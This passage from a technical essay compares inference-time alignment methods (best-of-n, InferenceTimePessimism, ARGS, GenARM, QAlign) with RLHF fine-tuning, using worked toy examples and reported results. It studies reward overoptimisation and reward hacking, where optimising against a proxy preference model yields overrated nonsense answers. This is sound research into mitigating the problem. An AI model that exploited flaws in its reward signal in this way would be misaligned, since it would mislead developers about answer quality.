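Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants with different values for the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation then reduces it. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted worse.

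Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

To find each peak, set the slope to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

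$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.2$ for both methods, with $\alpha = 1$ for best-of-n and $\alpha = 0.6$ for reinforcement learning. These values are invented for illustration and are not the fitted ones.

| KL (nats) | d | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
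| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | **1.25** | 1.04 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | 7.4 | −3.5 | **1.48** |
| 403 | 20.1 | −61 | 0 |

The gain from best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Best-of-64, at 3.2 nats, already achieves 92% of that peak. The gain falls to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. In practice, best-of-n therefore has some protection against the worst overoptimisation, because reaching it takes an impractical number of samples. PPO has no such limit, because more training steps keep moving the policy.

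Individual questions also vary a lot around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a confused answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold scores are imperfect too.

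### What makes the peak higher

Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores and overoptimised less. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep $\alpha$ the same for every proxy size and explain the improvement entirely by a smaller $\beta$. A small change in $\beta$ can have a large effect because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. In the illustration, reducing it from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gain from reinforcement learning, from 1.48 to 3.0, but raises the peak for best-of-n by only a third.

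Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty mainly stopped the policy from moving further, which a developer could also achieve by ending training earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on PPO's settings.

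They explained the shape of the curves with two kinds of error. In the first, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, so selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings only 0.75 points of gold score. This noise slows the rise in gold score but can never make it fall.

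The fall may instead happen because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, and a pattern the proxy learned may not hold for them. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

Fresh labels should help with this second kind of error. Suppose developers divide a training run of distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new preference model before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

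$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Under the formula, the stages therefore add $\beta d \log k$ to the gain. This supports Anthropic's weekly retraining, but the researchers did not test the prediction.

### Why KL is a poor yardstick for comparing the methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n to improve quality, and it also went far further in KL before quality began to fall. Best-of-n always samples from the original model, so its KL grows slowly. PPO starts each step from the previous step's policy, so its changes accumulate. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

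Some of those changes have nothing to do with reward. In the toy case of the blue sky, suppose the model can phrase the wrong answer in two ways, each with a probability of 0.3. If training happens to shift all of that probability to the first phrasing, KL rises by 0.42 nats and the reward doesn't change. That is more than the 0.30 nats the tilted distribution needed to double the mean reward. Best-of-n wouldn't add KL this way, because it preserves the relative probabilities of phrasings with equal scores.

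A small KL can also correspond to an important change in behaviour. A policy that gives a dangerous answer once in 100 times instead of once in 10,000 has moved by only about 0.04 nats. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues argue that KL is useful for comparing runs of a single method but should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise. For the same reason, plots of reward against KL, which are common in papers on decoding methods, tend to make best-of-n look better than it is.

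The researchers also plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods directly optimise. The two methods' curves looked much more alike on this plot. At first, PPO needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it went on to peak at a higher gold score.

This favours reinforcement learning if the developer knows when to stop training. The researchers could see the peak because they had the gold model, but a developer would have to keep testing the policy with people. WebGPT found that best-of-n did better, but its best-of-64 also gained from repeated browsing, and OpenAI tested only a couple of stopping points for its largest PPO model.

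These results come from 2022 and from policies far smaller than today's leading models. The gold and proxy models also both used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared errors that real people would not make. Later work has found the same general pattern of quality rising and then falling, but there is no good reason to expect the same constants.

### Making best-of-n safer with many samples

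Later researchers asked whether a decoding method could use more samples without eventually making answers worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can't do this in general. Up to constants and logarithms, and with rewards on a fixed scale, its shortfall compared with a good target policy is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

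$C$ measures how rarely the original model writes the target policy's answers. If the target policy always gives the good answer in the toy example, which the original model writes with probability 0.1, $C$ is 10. $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error on the original model's answers. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one is good, which shrinks the first term, but also that one is overrated, which increases the second.

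Suppose the toy case also includes a nonsense answer with a probability of 0.001 and a true value of 0, and the preference model scores it 10. The original model almost never writes this answer, so the error would be easy to miss when testing the preference model. But with 8,192 samples, best-of-n returns it almost every time.

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty based on another measure of distance, the $\chi^2$-divergence. The best policy for this new objective is

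$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right),$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially, so a huge score can't make a rare answer quite so dominant. To apply it, the method samples $n$ answers, estimates $\lambda$ from their scores, and then goes through candidates, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

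The next table applies the different methods to the toy case with the nonsense answer.

| Method | Chance of nonsense | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 91% | 0.09 |
| Tilted distribution, best β (about 2.1) | 8% | 0.69 |
| Pessimism, β = 1 | 1% | 0.94 |
| Pessimism, β = 0.1 | 9% | 1.82 |
| Best-of-38 | 4% | 1.91 |
| Best-of-8,192 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

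The tilted distribution does badly even with the best possible $\beta$. This matters for fine-tuning because PPO with a KL penalty trains the model toward that distribution, and a run of millions of samples would produce the nonsense answer thousands of times. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it is less sensitive to one enormous score. With a well-chosen $n$, it does better here than pessimism. Pessimism's advantage is that adding samples doesn't eventually ruin it.

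Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments that used four preference models to choose answers to mathematics and science questions, then checked whether the answers were correct. With a small open language model, Phi-3-Mini, and the weakest preference model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a better preference model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism raised it by 12.4%.

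Pessimism did better than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and preference model, but many differences were within the noise. The researchers also picked the best $\beta$ for pessimism while holding best-of-n at 8,192 samples, far more than most developers would use. In their main experiments, they compared the method only with best-of-n, not with a policy fine-tuned on the same preference model. The idea also applies to training, where some of the same researchers had already used the $\chi^2$ penalty.

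### Finding the right amount of optimisation

If best-of-38 works well and best-of-8,192 does very badly, another option is to look for the best $n$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is more likely than the others to be one that the preference model overrates.

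They prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem doesn't imply that the true reward always declines. The result makes tuning easier, because once a developer finds a peak, no larger $n$ will give a higher true reward.

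Their algorithm, HedgeTune, tunes $n$ in best-of-n, or the strength of selection in soft best-of-n, the randomised variant. It finds the best setting using a set of answers with both preference scores and true rewards. But someone has to supply the true rewards, and a rare failure like the nonsense answer may not appear among the tuning examples.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples for each query to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. Developers can adjust $\mu$ continuously, whereas $n$ in ordinary best-of-n must be a whole number. When the scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the output distribution is very close to the tilted distribution, with a KL at most 0.007 nats higher for the same expected score.

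A developer could therefore try different strengths of optimisation without fine-tuning a new model for each one. However, this argument is theoretical, and the three methods that HedgeTune tunes all work at decoding time. Khalaf and colleagues cite earlier papers for the claim that best-of-n often matches fine-tuning.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) adjusts the original model's probabilities as well as the reward. Its method, a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, combines several language models and preference models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to a chosen power. It treats a preference model as a distribution over answers with probabilities proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward. The method samples approximately from the combined distribution using an extension of soft best-of-n.

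With one language model and one preference model, this gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{a}\, e^{b\,r(x,y)}.$$

The tilted distribution is the case with $a = 1$. Raising $a$ makes rare answers much rarer before the preference model has any influence. In the toy case with $b = 1$, raising $a$ from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of nonsense from 91% to 3%. But it also holds back the good answer, which is fairly rare too, so the mean true value reaches only 0.56. Using several preference models could be a better defence if they don't all overrate the same answers.

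The weights therefore need careful calibration, and Wang and colleagues propose an algorithm for this. They report that it makes the method more robust to reward hacking while preserving its performance. They present inference-time methods as an alternative or complement to reinforcement learning, but they mainly claim improved robustness, not better performance than a fine-tuned policy.

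## 2023 to 2026: Guiding generation token by token, and how it compares with fine-tuning

Best-of-n sampling requires generating every candidate in full before rejecting any. Token-level guidance steers a single answer towards a high score as the model generates it. Plug and Play Language Models did this in 2019 with attribute classifiers. From 2023, researchers tried it with preference models, and some reported that it matched fine-tuning.

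### The exact rule for the next token

The target is still the tilted distribution, but a language model writes from left to right, so we need its next-token probabilities. Let $s$ be the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The value of $s$ is

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

where the average covers all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. For a finished answer there is nothing left to average, so $V = r$. Before the first token, the average is the sum $Z$ from the formula for the tilted distribution, so $V = \beta \log Z$.

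Adding up the tilted probabilities of all the answers that begin with $s$ gives

$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{V(s)/\beta}.$$

The probability of the next token $a$ is $\pi^*(sa)/\pi^*(s)$. The $Z$ cancels, which leaves

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V(sa) - V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

The rule multiplies each token's probability by $\exp(\Delta V/\beta)$, where $\Delta V$ is the change in value. Over a whole answer, these changes add up to $r - \beta \log Z$, so the rule recovers the tilted distribution exactly. In *REAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent rule from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied.

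Since $V(s)$ is the same for every candidate token, a decoding method needs only $V(sa)$ and can then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This requires summing over possible next tokens rather than all possible answers, so it is feasible to compute.

Suppose the three toy answers about the blue sky have two tokens each: "sea reflection" (wrong), "air somehow" (vague) and "air scattering" (good). The reference model starts with "sea" 60% of the time and "air" 40%. After "air", it writes "somehow" with probability 0.75 and "scattering" with 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the value is 0.77 at the start, 0 after "sea", and $\log(0.75e + 0.25e^2) = 1.36$ after "air".

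The rule gives "sea" a probability of $0.6\,e^{0-0.77} = 0.28$ and "air" $0.4\,e^{1.36-0.77} = 0.72$. After "air", it gives "somehow" 0.52 and "scattering" 0.48. Multiplying the token probabilities along each answer gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the same as before.

With exact values of $V$, token-level guidance would match a perfectly fine-tuned policy while generating only one answer per query. Nobody can compute $V$ for a real language model, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

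### Scoring an unfinished answer

The easiest estimate is the preference model's own score for the text so far. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, 2024) takes the reference model's most likely next tokens, scores the text with each one added, and combines that score with the token's log-probability. It then picks the token with the highest combined score or samples one.

Guiding generation token by token requires scores for unfinished answers, but the preference model learned from finished ones. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model trained only on whole answers may give an unfinished one any score, because the Bradley-Terry loss never includes unfinished answers. For example, a model could fit the comparisons perfectly and still give every answer a score of zero until its final token.

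In the toy case, such a model would leave the first token unguided. The wrong answer would keep its probability of 0.6, and the mean reward would reach only 0.59 instead of 1.06. A preference model might even score "air" below "sea", because "air" conveys so little on its own. If it gave "air" −1 and "sea" 0, guidance would produce the wrong answer 80% of the time. The mean reward would drop to 0.29, below the unguided model's 0.50, although the preference model ranks all three finished answers correctly.

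Real preference models start out as language models, so they may score fragments sensibly, though this isn't guaranteed. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments, guidance by a preference model trained to score whole answers did worse than PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model.

Another option is to have the reference model finish the text after each candidate token, then score the completed text. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, object to the amount of computation this takes. With 10 candidates per step and one completion each, a 128-token answer requires about 81,000 generated tokens, as many as best-of-635 sampling. The score of a single completion is also a noisy estimate of $V$.

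### Learning what an opening is worth

Researchers trained models to judge unfinished text before they used preference models to guide decoding. GeDi (2020) compared a text's likelihood under language models conditioned on wanted and unwanted attributes. FUDGE (2021) used "future discriminators", classifiers that predict from a fragment whether the finished text will have an attribute. If the reward is the log-probability of the attribute and $\beta = 1$, the probability that FUDGE estimates is exactly $e^{V}$, the quantity needed for guidance. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) cites FUDGE alongside the newer reward-guided methods.

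Reward-Augmented Decoding (2023) applied a similar idea to scores. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the method uses a squared-error loss to train a model to predict, from partial text, the score that a whole-answer model gives. They propose instead keeping the Bradley-Terry loss and applying it to the first token of each pair of answers, then to the first two tokens, and so on. Each fragment gets the label of the answer it came from. They acknowledge that people would find it hard to compare the fragments directly.

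With enough data, the score gap between two openings then reflects how often answers with one opening beat answers with the other. In the toy case, an answer beginning with "air" beats one beginning with "sea" 77% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.20. The exact gap in value is 1.36.

The difference arises because exact values at successive lengths must be consistent with each other, while this training fits each length separately. Rashid and colleagues prove that the resulting next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio between two different fine-tuned policies, one for the longer fragment and one for the shorter. The guided model therefore may not correspond to any single fine-tuned policy.

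Controlled Decoding (2023) learns a value function instead. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the reference model generates ten answers to each training prompt and a preference model scores them. A network that takes the language model's internal state as input then learns to predict the score. Its target at each token is its own average prediction one token later, except at the end of the answer, where the target is the actual score.

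This network estimates the plain average of the reward, which for "air" is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. The average is close to $V$ when guidance is weak but not when it is strong. As $\beta$ shrinks, $V$ after "air" approaches 2, the highest reward still possible, while the average stays at 1.25. The average is taken over answers that the unguided model would complete, so it undervalues openings that lead to excellent but uncommon answers.

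PPO also trains a value function to make its updates steadier, and developers usually discard it after training. PPO-MCTS (2023) keeps the value function and uses it to search through possible continuations. The policy being guided has already been trained with PPO, so this method combines fine-tuning with guided decoding.

GenARM takes a different route. Its reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_r$, and the reward of an answer is the log-probability that $\pi_r$ gives it. That is a sum over tokens, so every token gets its own reward. Xu and colleagues train $\pi_r$ on ordinary comparisons of whole answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. To write a token, they multiply the two models' probabilities:

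$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \pi_r(a \mid s)^{1/\beta}.$$

This takes one pass through each model per token. They also prove that this form can in principle represent any reward, because every reward equals some log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the toy case, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become the logarithms of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which differ by the same amounts.

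The proof applies to whole answers, however, and the next-token formula is only an approximation. In the toy case, $\pi_r$ gives "air" a probability of 0.91, the combined share of the two answers that begin with it. The formula picks "air" 87% of the time instead of 72%, because $\pi_r$ gives weight to high-scoring continuations regardless of how likely the reference model is to write them.

The table compares these estimates in the toy case with $\beta = 1$. It assumes that every method learns its own target perfectly and scores finished answers correctly, so the differences come only from the first token.

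| How the method scores the opening | "Air" minus "sea" | Wrong | Vague | Good | Mean reward | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 1.36 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Average reward (Controlled Decoding) | 1.25 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Comparisons of fragments (Rashid and colleagues) | 1.20 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Token-by-token reward model (GenARM) | 2.31 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 1.28 | 0.70 |
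| Whole-answer model that gives "air" 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Whole-answer model that gives "air" −1 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

GenARM gets a higher mean reward than the exact rule because it moves further from the reference model, 0.58 nats instead of 0.30. A developer could correct much of this difference by raising $\beta$. If a whole-answer model scores the openings of answers inaccurately, that is harder to correct, because the errors vary from one opening to the next.

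GenARM can also combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and a user can change their weights for each query. *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate models with one whose parameters depend on the chosen weights. *UniARM* (2026) also aims for a single model that covers several objectives.

Zhang and colleagues do without a preference model altogether. They compute each token's log-probability twice, with and without the user's stated preference in the prompt, and combine the two:

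$$\sum_t \Big[(1-\lambda)\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \lambda \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \text{preference})\Big].$$

Setting $\lambda$ above 1 exaggerates the effect of the stated preference. Suppose a student asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. An answer gets a higher score if mentioning the dislike in the prompt makes that answer more likely. Zhang and colleagues use this score to rank answers or parts of answers, and they compare their method mainly with other decoding-time methods.

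### Reported ties with PPO and DPO

Rashid and colleagues tested their method with two language models on three text-generation datasets. They report that it beat ARGS and Controlled Decoding and performed about as well as PPO and DPO. The improvement over ARGS is good evidence that training on fragments helps, since ARGS uses the same kind of decoding. The results are weaker evidence about how guidance compares with fine-tuning in general, because the guided model benefited from a preference model made for the purpose.

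Xu and colleagues report that GenARM matched DPO and decoded more efficiently than the other guidance methods they tried. The match with DPO is less surprising given that both methods fit a language model to the same kind of comparisons with nearly the same loss. DPO then uses the fitted model to write the answers, while GenARM uses it to adjust another model's output. If the fitted model is the same size as the model it guides, GenARM saves little training compared with DPO and roughly doubles the computation per token.

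The saving is much larger when a small reward model guides a large language model. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a reward model with 7 billion parameters guides a language model with 70 billion, which adds only about a tenth to the computation per token and avoids fine-tuning the larger model. Whether the guided model does as well as a fine-tuned one of 70 billion parameters depends on how much a small model's preferences can improve a large model's output.

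Neither result separates the effect of the method from the effect of the preference model. DPO has no separate preference model, so comparing guided decoding with DPO can hold the preference data constant but not the scores. A comparison with PPO isolates the effect of guidance better, provided that both methods use the same scores for finished answers.

### When a learned value function fails

In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran ARGS and Controlled Decoding on two open language models with about 8 billion parameters each. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants, and from SHP, a set of Reddit-style questions. They used public preference models called Skywork both to guide the decoding and to compute the scores in the table.

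| Language model and prompts | No guidance | ARGS | Controlled Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | No improvement |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | No improvement |

The researchers looked into the failure on Llama with HH-RLHF prompts. They had trained the value function on Skywork scores for 10,000 prompts with ten answers each, and the guided model's reward dropped quickly as they strengthened the guidance. They then rescored the same answers with another preference model, UltraRM-13b, and retrained the value function. The results became more stable, but the best setting improved the reward by only 0.06, which they considered indistinguishable from noise. Neither doubling the training data nor trying other learning rates and network designs helped.

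The choice of preference model therefore determined whether Controlled Decoding did harm or had no effect. But Controlled Decoding worked on Qwen with a different Skywork model, so the language model may matter as much. Wang and colleagues suggest that the value function didn't generalise because Llama's answers to the training prompts differed too much from its answers to the test prompts. ARGS avoids that problem because it applies the preference model directly.

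This is the opposite of what theory would suggest, since the learned value function has the sounder target. But a badly learned estimate of the right quantity can be worse than a crude score. Existing theory is of limited help here because, as *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) points out, it generally assumes a preference model of a given accuracy rather than covering what a developer can learn from a limited number of comparisons.

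The rewards in the table also come from the preference models that guided decoding, so they aren't independent evidence of quality. Wang and colleagues separately used GPT-4 to compare ARGS on Qwen with the unguided model. At the weakest setting, they saw no sign of overoptimisation. At stronger settings, the preference score kept rising, but GPT-4 rated the guided answer at least as good as the unguided one less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this.

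They also measured how much preference models disagree. For each of 300 prompts, Qwen wrote ten answers and the preference models ranked them. UltraRM and the Skywork model used with Qwen disagreed on 40% of pairs and picked the same best answer for only 20% of prompts, where chance would give 10%. If guidance and fine-tuning use different preference models, a comparison between them could easily be measuring this disagreement.

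Their own proposal is to reshape the scores before using them. They prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some limit $B$, the mean reward is highest when answers above a certain threshold get $B$ and the rest get 0. In the toy case with $B = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, only the good answer gets 2, and the mean reward rises from 1.06 to 1.08. But this moves the distribution 0.41 nats from the reference model, and lowering $\beta$ until the ordinary tilted distribution had moved that far would give a mean reward of 1.17. Any practical advantage must come from something else, such as better tolerance of errors in the scores.

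In practice they use a smoothed version of the threshold. It raised the average reward in every setting they reported, for example from 3.23 to 3.33 for ARGS in the first row of the table. GPT-4 rated answers from the reshaped scores equal to or better than answers from the original scores 67% of the time. They did not compare any of these methods with a policy trained by PPO or DPO.

This kind of guidance is also slow. ARGS took about 30 seconds per prompt with 10 candidate tokens at each step and 55 seconds with 20, and the extra candidates didn't improve the reward. Rashid's 2026 thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, concludes that stable guidance needs carefully designed token-level reward models, and proposes a faster version with little overhead.

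Guidance also slows diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) steers these models with gradients from a preference model, much as Plug and Play Language Models used gradients from a classifier. Computing the gradients took up most of the generation time. Reusing each gradient for several tokens, along with other shortcuts, made generation up to 4.4 times faster with similar preference scores.

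### QAlign: revising whole answers

It is possible to approach the tilted distribution without scoring a single fragment. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduce QAlign, which starts with a complete answer and keeps revising it. At each step, it picks a random position in the answer, keeps everything before it, and lets the language model rewrite the rest. The preference model scores the new answer, and QAlign accepts it with probability

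$$\min\!\left\{1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_{\text{new}}) - r(x,y_{\text{old}})}{\beta}\right)\frac{|y_{\text{old}}|}{|y_{\text{new}}|}\right\}.$$

The method always accepts a higher-scoring answer of the same length, and sometimes accepts a lower-scoring one. The ratio of lengths corrects for longer answers having more places to cut. The reference model writes every revision, so its probabilities cancel out of the formula and the method doesn't need access to them. It can therefore run on a closed model through an interface that continues a given text.

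In the toy case, suppose QAlign keeps "air" and rewrites the second token. If the current answer is the vague one, it proposes the good one 25% of the time and always accepts. If the current answer is the good one, it proposes the vague one 75% of the time and accepts $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of those proposals, so it switches 28% of the time. Switches in the two directions balance when the good answer is 0.91 times as common as the vague one, which is the same ratio as in the tilted distribution.

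This is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique for sampling from a distribution whose normalising sum is unknown. More steps bring QAlign closer to a fixed target distribution, whereas raising $n$ in best-of-n keeps moving the target towards higher scores. But the fixed target can still be bad. In the earlier toy case with an overrated nonsense answer, QAlign would eventually return that answer as often as the tilted distribution did.

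Faria and Smith choose a final answer by majority vote over the samples. For open-ended tasks, they return the sample that shares the most words with the others. Voting gives some protection against a strange answer with an inflated score, unless that answer appears repeatedly among the samples.

They compared QAlign with DPO using Tülu 3, a family of open models. Tülu 3 suits this comparison because its developers released a supervised model with 8 billion parameters, a DPO model trained from it on 271,000 comparisons, and a preference model trained on the same preference data. QAlign and the other decoding methods used the supervised model and the preference model. For the DPO model, they chose the final answer by majority vote among its samples. Each method used 1,024 samples per question, and the answers were scored automatically, independently of the preference model.

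| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Supervised, majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Supervised, vote weighted by reward | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Supervised, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

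The first two tests cover mathematics, the next two cover factual knowledge, and IFEval covers the ability to follow detailed instructions. Faria and Smith report that QAlign outperformed DPO. Its average was higher, but DPO did slightly better on three of the five tests, and most of QAlign's lead in the average comes from TruthfulQA. Without that test, the averages differ by about 0.3 points. QAlign's 2.2-point lead on MATH500 is 11 problems out of 500.

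Voting also accounts for much of the improvement. Faria and Smith report that QAlign scores 57% higher than a single sample from the supervised model, which implies that a single sample averages about 43. A majority vote without a preference model raises this to 62.3, and QAlign adds another 4.8 points.

QAlign and the DPO model used roughly equal compute at decoding time. QAlign rewrites half an answer per step on average, so it generates about half as many tokens as the DPO model does in 1,024 independent samples. But QAlign's preference model, which is the same size as the language model, also has to process the new text, and this brings the total compute to about the same level. Users would wait longer for QAlign because its steps must run one after another, while the DPO model's samples can run in parallel.

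Faria and Smith say that the comparison leaves out the compute for DPO training, which they estimate at $1.75 \times 10^{19}$ floating-point operations. That is about as much as QAlign uses to answer 3,600 questions, assuming 300 tokens per answer and two operations per parameter for each token. Leaving it out favours DPO, but the comparison also leaves out the compute for training the preference model, and that omission favours QAlign.

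DPO with voting had lower error rates than QAlign when both used little compute, and QAlign overtook it only with larger compute budgets. Fine-tuning was ahead at the budget of a single answer, which is all an assistant normally writes per request. On the same estimate, 1,024 steps of QAlign use as much compute as about 1,000 ordinary answers from the DPO model.

The vote over the DPO model's answers also didn't use the preference model, so QAlign had information at decoding time that the DPO model lacked. The experiment didn't test QAlign on the DPO model, which would have shown whether guidance still helps after fine-tuning. It is still the most carefully matched comparison of the two approaches in this line of work, and the result was close to a tie.

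### Tests closer to the everyday use of an assistant

These experiments don't closely match the choice a company like Anthropic faces. A direct test would use Constitutional AI's final preference model to guide decoding and compare the result with the policy Anthropic trained on that model's scores. Wang and colleagues used prompts from Anthropic's earlier dataset, but their preference models came from elsewhere and they had no trained policy to compare with. Token-level guidance would also need a new value function, because Anthropic trained its preference model on whole answers.

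Human judgments would matter more in such a test than in QAlign's, because people disagree about what makes a refusal thoughtful or a tone preachy. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, with 300 prompts per comparison. Such a judge is much cheaper than the crowdworkers Anthropic used, but it may share biases with a preference model trained on similar data, and the test would then overstate how much guidance helps.

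Some decoding methods are harder to use on long tasks that involve tools. WebGPT's best-of-64 sampling worked with browsing because each attempt could run separately from start to finish. A value function for such a task would have to predict what a search will return as well as what the language model will write. QAlign would have to return to the middle of an attempt and continue differently, which is easy for a paragraph of text but may be impossible after the model has sent an email or changed a file. A fine-tuned policy avoids both difficulties at decoding time because it only has to choose the next action. During training, however, it needs an environment where it can make mistakes safely.

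## 2022 to 2026: Why developers kept training: cost, and methods that train towards best-of-n

Cost explains why fine-tuning became the usual choice better than the experimental results do. A developer pays for training once but pays for extra samples at every query. In experiments that compared training with sampling, best-of-64 beat PPO in WebGPT, and QAlign roughly tied with a model trained by DPO.

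### How many queries pay for a training run

Let $C_{\text{train}}$ be the compute for a training run, $c_{\text{gen}}$ the compute for generating one answer, and $c_{\text{score}}$ the compute for scoring it. Best-of-n generates $n-1$ more answers per query than a fine-tuned model does, and scores all $n$. The training run therefore pays for itself after

$$Q^* = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{(n-1)\,c_{\text{gen}} + n\,c_{\text{score}}}$$

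queries. This assumes that both methods give equally good answers. It leaves out the cost of the preference model and its labels, because both methods need them.

Few developers have published the cost of such a run. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that using PPO to train the larger of its OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 graphics processors running for one day. The other inputs below are mostly assumptions.

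| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 320 GPU-days | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Size of the summariser and of the preference model | 6.7 billion parameters each | Stiennon and colleagues |
| Speed of each processor | 37.5 trillion operations per second | Assumption |
| Text in each pass | 560 tokens (a 512-token post and a 48-token summary) | Assumption |
| Operations per token | 2 per parameter | Assumption, a common rule of thumb |
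| Samples per query | 64 | Assumption |
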